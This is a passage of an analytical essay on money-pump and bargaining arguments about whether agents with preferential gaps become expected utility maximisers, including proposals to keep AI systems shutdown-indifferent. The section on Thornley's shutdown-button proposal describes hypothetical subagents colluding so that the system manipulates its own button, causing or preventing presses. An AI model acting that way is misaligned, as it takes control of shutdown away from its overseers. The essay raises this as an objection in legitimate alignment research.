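| Rule | Possible results if Lisbon gets worse by $1 | Possible results if Lisbon gets better by $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose freely wherever there is a gap | Lisbon, the town, Lisbon minus $1 | Lisbon, the town, Lisbon plus $1 |
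| Trade only for something strictly preferred | Lisbon | Lisbon |
| Never take an option worse than one turned down | Lisbon, the town | Lisbon, the town, Lisbon plus $1 |
| Caprice Rule | Lisbon, the town | The town, Lisbon plus $1 |

Lisbon minus $1 is a bad result in the souring pump because she could have kept Lisbon, and plain Lisbon is a bad result in the sweetening pump because she could have had the extra dollar. Only the Caprice Rule avoids both. Wentworth's rule prevents the loss but guarantees that she misses the gain. Thornley's first rule also prevents the loss, but in the sweetening pump it lets her keep plain Lisbon at the outset because she hasn't turned down anything better, unless refusing the town counts as turning down everything it would have led to. The Caprice Rule avoids this ambiguity because she considers both steps together before taking either.

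Both of Thornley's rules make her choice depend on more than the options she can still reach. Gustafsson's argument for completeness excludes this, because he holds that only those options determine whether a choice is rational. Once she has the town job, the original Lisbon offer is gone, so it can't make choosing the worse Lisbon job irrational. Thornley answers that the argument about AI depends on a prediction, not a standard of rationality. The prediction is that advanced systems will ignore options they turned down earlier, and he says they have an obvious reason not to.

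Thornley showed that his first rule never makes an agent choose against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. He has since become less confident in assuming that advanced AI will know the trades in advance. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model how an AI system behaves. A system that receives offers one at a time, forgets what it has refused and picks at random between options it can't compare will eventually be exploited by the souring pump.

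### A theorem about agents with gaps

The single-souring and single-sweetening pumps are short, and an agent might withstand both but still fail in a longer series of choices. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) addresses this with a general result. It distinguishes pumps in which the agent's preferences require every step from pumps in which they only permit it. The woman's pumps are of the second kind. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it is safe from both kinds. Such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

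The preferences only have to satisfy a condition named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. If the agent considers each option in a chain at least as good as the next, it must not strictly prefer the last to the first. This allows preferences that are incomplete or even intransitive. For example, an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, but doesn't rank A against C, satisfies the condition and violates transitivity.

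The agent also needs a rule for choosing. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) proposed one for single choices, called Strong Maximality. The agent discards every option worse than another available one, then any option it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this rule to whole plans and adds a way of breaking ties. Among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent avoids any that was worse than another such plan at an earlier point.

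An agent that follows this rule never ends up with an outcome worse than one it could have reached by another plan, provided its preferences meet Suzumura's condition and it knows what each choice leads to. The result extends to uncertain outcomes if there are also finitely many choices, the agent has definite probabilities, and its preferences don't change along the way. For an agent that makes a fresh plan at every step, the probability of an event must also not depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards. An agent that reasons backwards from its last choices doesn't need this condition. The tie-breaking step is essential here, since Petersen also shows that backward reasoning with Bradley's original rule can leave an agent with less than it could have had.

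So a system can be safe from sure losses and missed gains without having complete preferences, but that doesn't make incomplete agents likely. A selection process would still have to find a rule of this kind and keep it. In a discussion of the proposal, one critic argued that anybody who can build an agent that follows the rule can just as easily build one with complete preferences, which doesn't need the rule. If training favours simple solutions, it might therefore produce complete preferences, though the cause would be simplicity rather than exploitation.

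### Acting as if one preferred

Wentworth raised a different objection in a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He suggested that Petersen's agent completes its preferences at the start, when it picks one of the acceptable plans, and from then on acts like an agent with complete preferences that ranks this plan highest. He cared about what the agent does, so it made no difference to him that other plans were also acceptable. He had a practical reason to focus on behavior, since some researchers hope to use preferential gaps to keep AI systems willing to be shut down.

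The post had already addressed this worry with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule has set off towards the hay, we can predict that it will arrive there, but it still picked its direction arbitrarily. In his reply to Wentworth, Petersen pointed out that an agent with gaps in its preferences may choose differently when it sees the same options again. If it can choose between the town, Lisbon, and Lisbon plus a dollar, it might pick the town the first time and Lisbon plus a dollar the next, which it wouldn't do if it preferred the town.

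The test that distinguishes gaps from indifference can also distinguish a preference from a plan. Suppose the woman has taken the town job and expects no further offers. The Lisbon employer then offers her a dollar more than before. If she had come to prefer the town job, she would refuse. Under Petersen's rule she may accept or refuse, because nothing she has turned down was better than either job. The rule also lets her reconsider at every step, so she isn't bound by her original plan. Petersen's reply succeeds on this point, because an agent who picks arbitrarily can make the same choice as an agent with a preference and still respond differently to a later offer.

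But Wentworth's worry applies again when an unexpected offer has worse terms. If the Lisbon employer offers her the job again for a dollar less, she has to refuse, since she has already turned down a better Lisbon job. She will refuse every time, just as if she preferred the town. Petersen calls this trammelling, and it can remove most of a preferential gap. Suppose she would take the town over a Lisbon salary below $50,000, would take Lisbon above $70,000, and has a preferential gap in between. While she is in the town job, the Lisbon employer offers $65,000 and she happens to say no. The rule then makes her refuse anything below $65,000, so her effective gap shrinks from $20,000 to $5,000. If she also refused $69,000, the gap would be only $1,000.

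Petersen proves that trammelling has a limit, but the proof assumes that comparability is transitive, meaning that if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. Options then fall into separate classes, and the agent always remains free to choose among the best of each class. The woman's preferences don't meet this assumption, because she can compare a $60,000 Lisbon job with an $80,000 one, and the $80,000 one with the town, but not the $60,000 one with the town. The assumption fits gaps that no amount of money could close, but many ordinary gaps close once the improvement is large enough.

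The objection that the agent completes its preferences as it goes is partly right for these ordinary gaps. The agent can behave much like one with complete preferences, but only over the choices it has faced. The preferences it appears to have also depend on its history. Someone with the same initial preferences who never received the $65,000 offer would still have the whole gap. Selection on behaviour can't separate a trammelled agent from one with complete preferences until they face a new choice.

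### What the pressure needs in order to act

An agent whose flawed preferences make it exploitable in principle may never be exploited. Bales points out that there is no benefit in being immune to purely hypothetical exploitation. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to make the offers. If an AI system has cyclic preferences that involve some rare mineral, only somebody who has the mineral can profit from them. Anyone determined to profit can also use false information, as swindlers usually do, or threats, as bullies usually do, and both methods work on agents whose preferences satisfy every axiom.

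Inconsistent preferences can waste a system's resources even when no one is exploiting them. An animal that preferred feeding place A to B, B to C, and C to A would wear itself out walking between them. But the waste builds up only if the circumstances recur often enough. Since this kind of waste arises only in situations the system actually meets, it gives the system a reason to be consistent in those situations but not in others.

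The selection process also has to detect the loss. Suppose a trader takes three dollars a day from the founders' company by leading it round its cycle of cities, which comes to $1,095 a year. If the company's annual profit rises and falls by $100,000 for other reasons, investors who compare companies by their profits will almost never notice. Missed gains are even harder to detect, since they don't appear in the accounts. They affect selection only if a rival takes them and outgrows the others. Similarly, a machine learning training process can't penalise an inconsistency that doesn't show up in any of its training situations.

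A system that modifies itself faces a further difficulty. Bales imagines an AI system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. To give the successor consistent preferences, it has to leave out one of its own. Suppose the successor prefers A to C. It would then pay to get A instead of C, which the original system would regard as paying to make things worse. So the repair that Omohundro expected has a drawback by the system's own standards. Competition could still remove the system, since that doesn't require its consent.

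Making a system's preferences consistent also takes effort, which might save the system more money if it went into improving its judgment of the stock market. Bales adds that maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable unless a system describes the world fairly coarsely. More intelligence may make consistency harder, since an agent that notices finer differences has more preferences to reconcile. He notes that psychologists have observed that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms that humans violate. He doesn't consider this decisive.

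Bales concludes that the disadvantages of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits, but still accepts that the pressure of exploitation makes AI systems more like expected utility maximisers than they would otherwise be. This applies especially to situations that they face often and in which someone is likely to exploit them. Bales leaves open how close they come to maximising expected utility.

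Finally, the pressure changes preferences only if there is no easier way to stop the loss, such as refusing to deal with the trader or never reopening a decision. Bales observes that many real company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce exactly the founders' cycle, despite fierce commercial competition. He infers that the cycles rarely do boards much harm, or that majority voting has advantages that make up for the harm.

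## Contracts among the parts that complete preferences

A unanimity committee misses gains because its members judge each trade separately. A binding agreement covering many future trades would let them collect those gains, and it would also change what the committee as a whole prefers. Wentworth accepted this argument after his debate with Nate Soares, and he and David Lorell set it out in *Why Not Subagents?*. They conclude that a system with preferential gaps has an incentive to fill them (preference completion), either through a contract among its subagents or through a commitment it makes in advance.

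### The pizza contract

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, two people called David and John have to share a pizza. Their utilities are:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David swap their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, because John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni.

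Suppose John promises not to veto the swap to anchovy, and David promises in return not to veto the swap to pepperoni. The pair now has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

Whether both gain depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose that in 30 cases they hold mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and in 60 they hold anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, they end up with 30 mushroom pizzas and 60 anchovy, worth 210 to David and 120 to John. If both always lift their vetoes, they get 30 anchovy and 60 pepperoni, worth 210 to each. John gets the whole benefit, and with one more offer of pepperoni, the deal would leave David worse off.

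Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. John always lifts his veto, but David lifts his only half the time. Thirty mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 30 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni, so there are still 60 anchovy pizzas, and in effect 30 mushroom pizzas have become pepperoni. David's total rises from 210 to 240 and John's from 120 to 150.

Other rates would also work. With these utilities, John gains if David lifts his veto more than a quarter of the time, and David gains as long as he sometimes keeps it. But at exactly half, both gain under any utilities with the same rankings, however much David loves anchovy or John hates it. This is because the amount of anchovy stays the same, and the only change is from a pizza both like less to one both like more.

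A rate like this always exists. If both always lift their vetoes, the amount of anchovy goes up, goes down or stays the same. Here it goes down, so David should lift his veto less often. If he never lifted it, the amount would go up, so some rate in between keeps it constant. If the amount went up when both always lifted their vetoes, John would lift his less often instead.

These 90 cases are separate, but in Wentworth and Lorell's model the pair receives a series of random offers, so one swap affects the next. A pair that holds mushroom can swap it directly for pepperoni, but once the pair has moved to anchovy, David may block a swap to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a contract can have knock-on effects like this one.

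In a small version, the pair starts with cheese and gets three offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni or sausage. The table shows how many of the 64 possible sequences of offers leave the pair with each pizza.

| Vetoes lifted | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 9 | 14 | 37 | 207 | 207 |
| John's only | 1 | 13 | 13 | 37 | 214 | 202 |
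| Both | 1 | 7 | 19 | 37 | 208 | 214 |
| John's always, David's with probability 2/3 (average) | 1 | 9 | 17 | 37 | 210 | 210 |

The knock-on effect is real, since pepperoni becomes slightly rarer if only John lifts his veto. But the randomised contract still works, because compared with no contract it turns three mushroom results into pepperoni and changes nothing else.

Wentworth and Lorell have the parties draw the random numbers once, as soon as they sign. One time in three, David keeps his veto permanently, and John can expect a total of 202, less than the 207 he would have had without a contract. John would then want to withdraw, so the contract benefits both of them only if neither can leave after the draw.

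### Which gaps give the members a reason to sign

Only some gaps create this opportunity. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* if there are three options A, B and C such that the system prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. In the pizza example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. No utility function can represent these preferences, for the same reason that none could represent the preferences among the town job, the Lisbon job and the Lisbon job with an extra dollar.

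The committee with one pepperoni lover and one mushroom lover had a milder gap in its preferences, which a utility function can represent by assigning 0 to cheese, 1 to either single topping, and 2 to both together. The committee refuses free swaps between the single toppings, but Wentworth and Lorell still count it as a utility maximiser that needs a small reward before it will trade.

The milder kind of gap easily becomes strongly incomplete, though. If a pizza with slightly more pepperoni is added to the menu, the committee prefers it to the ordinary pepperoni pizza but has no preference between either of these and mushroom. The same happens whenever a slightly improved version of one option is added and the committee still has no preference between it and the other option.

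If the pattern doesn't occur, the preferences fit a utility function. Options belong to the same group when the system has no preference between them. Suppose it prefers Y to X, and let Z be any other option in X's group. The system must have a preference between Y and Z, or else X, Y and Z would form the pattern. It can't prefer Z to Y, because it would then also prefer Z to X, which is in the same group. So it prefers Y to Z as well. The groups therefore form a single ranking, and each option's utility can be the position of its group in the ranking.

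This utility function ranks outcomes but not gambles over them. Expected utility maximisation also requires the independence and continuity axioms, which the pizza argument doesn't establish. When a commenter asked about independence, Wentworth answered that he hadn't looked into it much. The commenter suspected that the commitments that make preferences complete might undermine independence, so that an agent could have one but not both.

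### Which preferences are stable

Wentworth and Lorell's main claim is that when a committee's members can make any contract they like, the only stable preferences are those that amount to a utility function. As long as the committee's preferences are strongly incomplete, some contract would improve the expected result for every member, so the members have a reason to change them. Once the preferences are no longer strongly incomplete, they amount to a utility function.

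The argument shows that the members have a reason to make a contract, but it is less informative about which one they will make. One commenter imagined that offers to swap anchovy for pepperoni were three times as common as offers to swap mushroom for anchovy. David would then lift his veto only a third of the time. If the pair held mushroom and received one offer of each kind, in the right order, it would still fail to get pepperoni two times out of three. Wentworth replied that he and Lorell weren't trying to find the best contract, only to show that some contract is better than staying strongly incomplete. Choosing a contract is a bargaining problem, and Wentworth and Lorell allow that the bargaining may break down.

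In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth suggested that the argument also applies to a single agent, which has no members to sign a contract. Wherever subagents would trade with each other, a single agent with the same incomplete preferences would commit in advance to the same result. He added that he had never worked through the mathematics. Petersen answered that an agent following his rule already avoids every plan that is worse than another available one, so there is no commitment it would strictly prefer to make. But he saw collusion as a serious hurdle to building an agent with incomplete preferences out of actual subagents.

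Their example was an AI system with a shutdown button. Thornley had proposed giving such a system no preference between outcomes in which someone presses the button and outcomes in which nobody does, so that it wouldn't use resources to influence the button. The proposal also led Wentworth to write up the contract argument. Suppose one subagent cares how well things go if someone presses the button, and another cares how well they go if nobody does. They could agree to cause a press when the prospects after a press are unusually good, and to prevent one when the prospects without it are better. Both would expect to gain, and the system would manipulate its own button. This is a strong objection to a system built from subagents, but it has less force against Petersen's single agent, which contains no parties to make such a deal.

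### Why the members may fail to agree

Even real members may not reach a contract that would benefit them all. The two members of Atticus, one of whom prefers A and the other B, faced a prisoner's dilemma when they didn't know which option they would start with. The table gives the expected payoffs for a milder disagreement, in which each member values its favourite at 4 instead of 10 and still values the dollar at 1. The first number in each cell is the payoff for the member who prefers A.

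| | B's supporter lifts its veto | B's supporter keeps its veto |
|---|---|---|
| **A's supporter lifts its veto** | 3, 3 | 0.5, 4.5 |
| **A's supporter keeps its veto** | 4.5, 0.5 | 2, 2 |

Lifting both vetoes benefits the members only in expectation. Whichever option the committee starts with, one member would have been better off if both had kept their vetoes. Gietelink Oldenziel and his co-authors list four conditions under which the members can escape the dilemma.

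The first is repetition. Suppose each member lifts its veto as long as the other does, and vetoes forever after if the other breaks the agreement. A member that cooperates expects 3 in every round, while one that breaks the agreement expects 4.5 once and 2 in each later round. Cooperation is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 60%. If the members can see what the committee is holding before they decide, the temptation to break the agreement is greater, and the chance has to be at least 75%. The required chance also rises when the members disagree more strongly. If each valued its favourite at 10, even members who decide before seeing what the committee is holding would need a chance of about 82%.

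For repetition to sustain cooperation, members must also be able to observe and remember each other's vetoes. They must not know which round is the last. If they did, neither would have a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Departments of a company often meet these conditions, but it is harder to say what would count as one motive remembering that another had broken a deal.

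A credible commitment device works even if the members meet only once, but something has to enforce the commitment, as courts do for people. Remembering the contract may not be enough. Once the draw has gone against John, Gustafsson's objection to Thornley's rules applies to him too, because the contract's having once been a good bet doesn't improve any of his present options. For the contract to hold, it must penalize breaking the promise, remove the veto, or give John a new preference for keeping his word.

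The members may also cooperate if they are so similar that they will certainly make the same decision. The choice is then between 3 for both and 2 for both, so each lifts its veto. For this to work, they must reason alike even though they want different things, and each must treat its own decision as settling the other's. A member that considers only what its decision causes would still keep its veto, since its decision doesn't cause the other's. Gietelink Oldenziel and his co-authors infer that an agent made of similar subagents should be more coherent than one made of dissimilar ones.

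Finally, the members may be able to read each other's source code. Suppose each member is a program that lifts its veto if it finds a proof that the other will do the same. Both programs then lift their vetoes, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is "both programs lift their vetoes". If it were provable, each program would find a proof that the other lifts its veto and would lift its own, which would make the statement true. By the theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so each program finds the proof it needs.

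This assumes that each program can read the other accurately, has enough time to find the proof, and will act as its code implies. People meet these conditions only very roughly. Gietelink Oldenziel and his co-authors think this kind of cooperation may extend much further than anyone has proved, particularly among the parts of one mind or between a person's earlier and later selves. That is a conjecture, and the most speculative of the four solutions.

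Private information is a problem even when the members can enforce a contract. One commenter pointed to the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem in economics, which concerns a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of a good and aren't sure that a trade would benefit both. Under broad conditions, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy, because each side has an incentive to misstate its valuation. David could similarly exaggerate his love of anchovy to keep his veto more often.

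Soares is more optimistic about capable agents. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, he suggests asking whether the participants could find a way to end up richer if they were all as clever as he is and strongly driven to get more goods. If they could, he expects them to fight to set up whatever side channels they need. Wentworth and Lorell add that outsiders have a motive to help, since a third party could arrange a mutually beneficial contract for a share of the gains. A commenter gave the example of San Francisco Bay Area residents who veto one another's building projects. An entrepreneur could offer each resident a contract to refrain from vetoing with a certain probability, set so that they all expect to gain. Such disputes go on for years, which suggests that these contracts are hard to arrange or that the gains are smaller than they look.

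### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley accepts that a contract can benefit a committee that trades only for something it strictly prefers. But he argues, using a dilemma about foresight, that not every agent with preferential gaps can benefit from one.

Suppose an agent has a mushroom pizza and knows that it can swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. If it follows the Caprice Rule, it compares whole sequences of trades and makes both swaps, so it gains nothing from a contract. If it can't foresee later trades, it may keep the mushroom pizza and miss the pepperoni, but it never learns that pepperoni was available, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Thornley compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that, unknown to him, would have won.

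Wentworth replied that an agent may look ahead but not know which trades it will be offered, as when David and John have to decide about anchovy before they know whether anyone will offer pepperoni. Thornley extended his rule to cover this case. Suppose the woman with the Lisbon offer can swap it for the job in her sister's town, and there is a 50% chance that the Lisbon employer will then offer her a dollar more. If she plans to accept that offer, she is choosing between Lisbon for certain and an even chance of the town or Lisbon plus a dollar. She takes whichever she prefers, and if she has no preference, neither choice is a mistake by her own standards.

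Another commenter objected that staying with Lisbon is still a mistake. If the better offer comes, she would have done better to swap. If it doesn't come, she would have had the town job, which is no worse than Lisbon in her eyes. So the swap turns out either better or not worse, and she should prefer it. Thornley answered that this principle leads to a cycle:

- The town is better than an even chance of the town minus a dollar or Lisbon plus a dollar.
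- That gamble is better than Lisbon.
- Lisbon is better than an even chance of Lisbon minus a dollar or the town plus a dollar.
- That gamble is better than the town.

In each comparison, she prefers the better-ranked option under one result of the coin toss and has no preference under the other. Anyone who accepts the principle and has a gap of this kind therefore has cyclic preferences. This gives an agent with gaps a good reason to reject the principle, though a defender of complete preferences could equally take it as a reason not to have gaps. The commenter later came to think, with about 80% confidence, that the Caprice Rule does protect an agent against money pumps and leaves it no reason to modify itself.

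The other half of the dilemma concerns agents without foresight. Richardson, another participant in the discussion, points out that an agent with cyclic preferences might not care about the money it loses, since each trade satisfies its preferences at the time. He expects advanced agents to behave better because something with more foresight has penalised their losses. Wentworth and Lorell had the same possibility in mind. The parties in their argument ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign a contract. This would be odd for a person, but it makes sense if a designer, evolution or a training process sets the preferences beforehand.

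Thornley accepts that such a process could fill the gaps, but he notes that this differs from the usual conclusion that advanced agents will themselves recognise that they must maximise expected utility. If the pressure comes from designers, they may also choose to leave the gaps. Thornley says he is still trying to work out whether training allows them that choice.

### When commitment doesn't help

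Thornley also argues that filling a gap need not reduce an agent's mistakes, even when a designer with foresight does it. Suppose an agent without foresight has a gap between A and B, and chooses A with probability p. It will face one of two money pumps, each with probability 0.5. In one of them, choosing A is a mistake because choosing B would have led to an offer of A plus a dollar. In the other, choosing B is a mistake because choosing A would have led to an offer of B plus a dollar. The chance of a dominated outcome, one that is worse than another the agent could have had, is

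0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

The value of p makes no difference, so the designer gains nothing by making the agent always choose A or always choose B. A single ranking of A and B can't avoid both pumps, since one requires choosing B and the other requires choosing A. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that members may have to commit to policies instead of fixed preferences. A policy that depended on which offers were coming would avoid both pumps, but an agent that could follow it would have the foresight it needs for the Caprice Rule.

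Commitment helps more as the probabilities become less equal. If an agent has a 0.6 probability of facing the pump that punishes A, always choosing B reduces its chance of a dominated outcome to 0.4. But minimizing that chance isn't always best, even for an agent with complete preferences. Suppose a man with a $60,000 job can swap it for a $40,000 job, which has a 60% chance of leading to one that pays $61,000. If he always swaps, he ends up with less than he could have had 40% of the time, compared with 60% if he always stays. But swapping gives him an average salary of only $52,600, so he is better off staying, which is more often a mistake but costs him $1,000 when it is, rather than $20,000.

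Wentworth responded that the agent in such examples is only indifferent between keeping its gaps and filling them. He suspects that small examples produce this result because they give most possible trades a probability of zero, and that the result would matter much less in a world with many opportunities to trade. Petersen replied that his theorems apply to decision problems of any size. This supports Thornley's claim that an agent with gaps can avoid missed gains, but it doesn't answer Wentworth's point about agents without foresight. For them, exactly balanced pumps would be a coincidence, and any imbalance gives a designer some reason to fill the gap, though a weak one if the imbalance is small.

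### Different beliefs and irreversible choices

The pizza contract also assumes that David and John agree about which offers are likely. Suppose John expects 60 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and only 30 to swap anchovy for pepperoni, while David expects 30 and 120. By John's estimate, he breaks even only if David lifts his veto at least as often as John does. By David's estimate, he breaks even only if he lifts his veto at most half as often as John. No pair of rates satisfies both. Wentworth and Lorell point out that differing beliefs also allow bets and insurance, which might make a deal possible. For example, John could bet David that there will be more offers of anchovy than of pepperoni. They leave open whether this always works.

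Some states are impossible to leave. One commenter imagined that John prefers freedom to prison and prison to death. If David is dead and John is in prison, a contract might in theory take them through a state in which John is dead and David is alive, and then to one in which David is dead and John is free. Nobody can make those swaps, because they require bringing the dead back to life. Another commenter replied that what matters is that these offers have zero probability, whatever the reason. Wentworth agreed, and said that a weaker version of his argument survives, in which the system would be indifferent between filling the gap in its preferences and leaving it. That indifference removes the incentive on which the stability claim depends.

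The first commenter then described John and David slowly dying on a desert island. A boat may come with room for only one of them. Neither will agree to a contract under which only the other survives, so the commenter expects the bargaining to fail and one to kill the other. Suppose that in a fight each has a 45% chance of winning and there is a 10% chance that both die. Both should then prefer to toss a coin for the seat, which gives each a 50% chance of survival. But whoever loses the toss faces certain death if he keeps his promise and still has a 45% chance if he fights. A contract to toss a coin would benefit both of them, but someone else would have to enforce it.

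The last objections are to the commitment itself. Members could all prefer to keep the gap because they dislike the effort of negotiating or object to settling a matter by lottery. The man who would refuse to exchange his children for other possible children has a more serious objection. In the original version of his case, someone offers him a pill before he has any children that would make him permanently indifferent between all the families he might have, so that he could later accept rewards for switching. He rejects the pill because of what it would make him willing to do. The commenter who invented the case grants that there may be selection pressure towards indifference, but thinks people should fight it.

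One could answer that the man's real options include how he comes to have his family, and that his preferences over these fuller options may be complete. This defends the contract argument, but we can no longer use it to predict that he will accept the trades that made the gap in his preferences look wasteful.

Most gaps have no such defence. Thornley concedes that an agent normally has a reason to protect its preferences but may have none to protect its gaps. An agent that prefers X to Y will resist a change that would make it choose Y, but if it has no preference between them, a change that makes it always choose X leads to nothing it currently considers worse. So an agent may let its gaps close even when no money pump or contract gives it a reason to close them. Thornley mentions the philosopher Timothy L. Williamson's argument that agents will often want to keep their gaps, because closing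 one changes their choices among other options in ways they would now regard as bad. The short version of the argument didn't convince Thornley, but the man who refuses the pill reasons in much the same way.

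## What kind of agent a bargain produces

David and John's contract completes their ranking of pizzas, but their preferences may still violate the independence axiom. The standard view is that if the parts of a system reach a binding agreement, the whole maximises a single utility function, which is a weighted sum of the parts' utilities. Ngo thinks the parts will more often agree on a procedure for making decisions, which may not have a utility function.

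### Harsanyi's theorem

The standard answer rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s. It has three assumptions:

- Each member of the group is an expected utility maximiser.
- The group is also an expected utility maximiser, and everyone uses the same probabilities.
- If every member considers x at least as good as y, so does the group.

The group's utility function must then have the form

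U(x) = b + Σ aᵢ Uᵢ(x),

where Uᵢ is the utility function of member i, the weights aᵢ are zero or positive, and b is a constant that doesn't affect any choice. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor, in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, concludes that a weighted sum is the only sane way to combine utility functions. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the founders of the company would still need an exchange rate between their utilities.

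*Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* uses a small example to show why the group's utility has to be a sum of its members' utilities. In its example, the outcome (2, 0) gives the first of two people a utility of 2 and the second 0, and the group doesn't care which of them gets the 2. The group is then indifferent between (2, 0) and a coin toss between (2, 0) and (0, 2). But each person expects a utility of 1 from the toss, so each considers the toss exactly as good as (1, 1), and the group must too. The group is therefore indifferent between (1, 1) and (2, 0), which means it cares about total utility and not how evenly its members share it.

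The second assumption, that the group is an expected utility maximiser, matters most here. Because the theorem assumes this, it shows which maximiser a group would have to be, but not whether bargaining would produce one.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed a different way to combine two parties' interests in 1950. Let d₁ and d₂ be the utilities they would get if the talks failed, which together form the disagreement point. Among the outcomes that leave neither party below that point, the Nash bargaining solution is the one that maximises the product of their gains:

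(U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂).

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing ten cakes, and each one's utility is the number of cakes they get. If they can't agree, Alice gets two cakes, Bob gets none and the rest spoil. Their gains from an agreement add up to eight, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. So each gains four, and Alice ends up with six cakes and Bob with four. If they took five each, the product of their gains would be 3 × 5 = 15, which is less than 4 × 4 = 16.

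This method doesn't need an exchange rate. If we measured Alice's utility in tenths of a cake, every product would be ten times as large, and the same division would still have the largest product. Maximizing an unweighted sum, however, would give her all the cakes, because each cake would add ten to the total if she got it and only one if Bob did.

### Ngo's cake case

Ngo uses a similar example to argue against the weighted sum. Alice and Bob, whose utilities are again linear in cake, want to merge into a single expected utility maximiser. If its utility function gives one person's utility more weight, that person gets every cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent is indifferent between all divisions. It might divide the cakes evenly, but anyone could get it to hand all of Alice's cakes to Bob by offering it an extra crumb of cake.

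Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cakes, which seems fairer than simply giving one of them all the cakes. But an expected utility maximiser can't strictly prefer the toss to both of its results, because the utility of the toss is the average of their utilities, and an average can't be higher than both numbers.

Such a preference also directly violates the independence axiom. Suppose the pair prefers the toss both to Alice getting everything and to Bob getting everything. An uneven lottery could give Alice a 25% chance of winning and Bob a 75% chance.

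- The toss is better than Alice getting everything. Combine each with an equal chance that Bob gets everything. The first combination is the uneven lottery and the second is the toss, so by independence the uneven lottery is better than the toss.
- The toss is better than Bob getting everything. Combine each with an equal chance of the toss. The first combination is still the toss and the second is the uneven lottery, so by independence the toss is better than the uneven lottery.

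The pair can't consistently prefer each to the other, so it has to give up either the preference for the toss or the axiom.

### Fairness and the independence axiom

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant would give up the axiom. In his example, a married couple, also called Alice and Bob, are deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta, Bob prefers Boston, and Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of a job in California. He would like living there far more than in either city, and Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They agree to move to California if he gets the job. Since Bob will probably get what he wants, they also agree to move to Atlanta if he doesn't.

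This violates independence, because adding the same 80% chance of California to both options reversed the couple's preference between Atlanta and Boston. Garrabrant calls their preferences geometrically rational. The couple calculate each person's expected utility from a plan, then compare plans by the geometric mean of those expected utilities. With equal weights, this ranks plans in the same order as the product of the expected utilities, which is the Nash product with the disagreement point at zero.

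The following utilities fit the story. Alice assigns 3 to Atlanta and 2 each to Boston and California, while Bob assigns 1 to Atlanta, 3 to Boston and 10 to California.

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.6 | 17.2 |

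No fixed weighted sum produces this reversal. In moving from Boston to Atlanta, Alice gains one unit and Bob loses two, so the sum is higher for Atlanta only if Alice's weight is more than twice Bob's. California doesn't affect this comparison.

One objection is that the couple are open to a money pump. Once they learn that Bob didn't get the job, someone could offer to move them from Atlanta to Boston for a penny, and they would have chosen Boston if California had never been an option. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse, because their concern for fairness covers what might have happened as well as what did, and Bob had a chance at California. Gustafsson excludes this kind of reasoning because it makes the choice depend on options that are no longer available.

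Critics raised three further objections to Garrabrant's argument. One was that the description of the outcomes should include the job offer, so that "Atlanta after no offer" and "Atlanta when there was never any prospect of an offer" can have different utilities. This restores the axiom, but the same kind of redescription could make almost any behaviour consistent.

Another pointed out that both would do better with insurance, under which they move to Boston if the job falls through and Bob more than compensates Alice for it. Garrabrant agreed that they should maximise a sum of their utilities if they can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, but he had deliberately chosen a decision so large that compensation might be impossible.

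The third objection was that a couple's rule for settling disputes isn't a preference. Garrabrant asked why Bob should be able to have preferences if the couple can't. If a person also consists of parts that bargain, the objection applies to individuals too.

### Why an efficient bargain leads back to a maximiser

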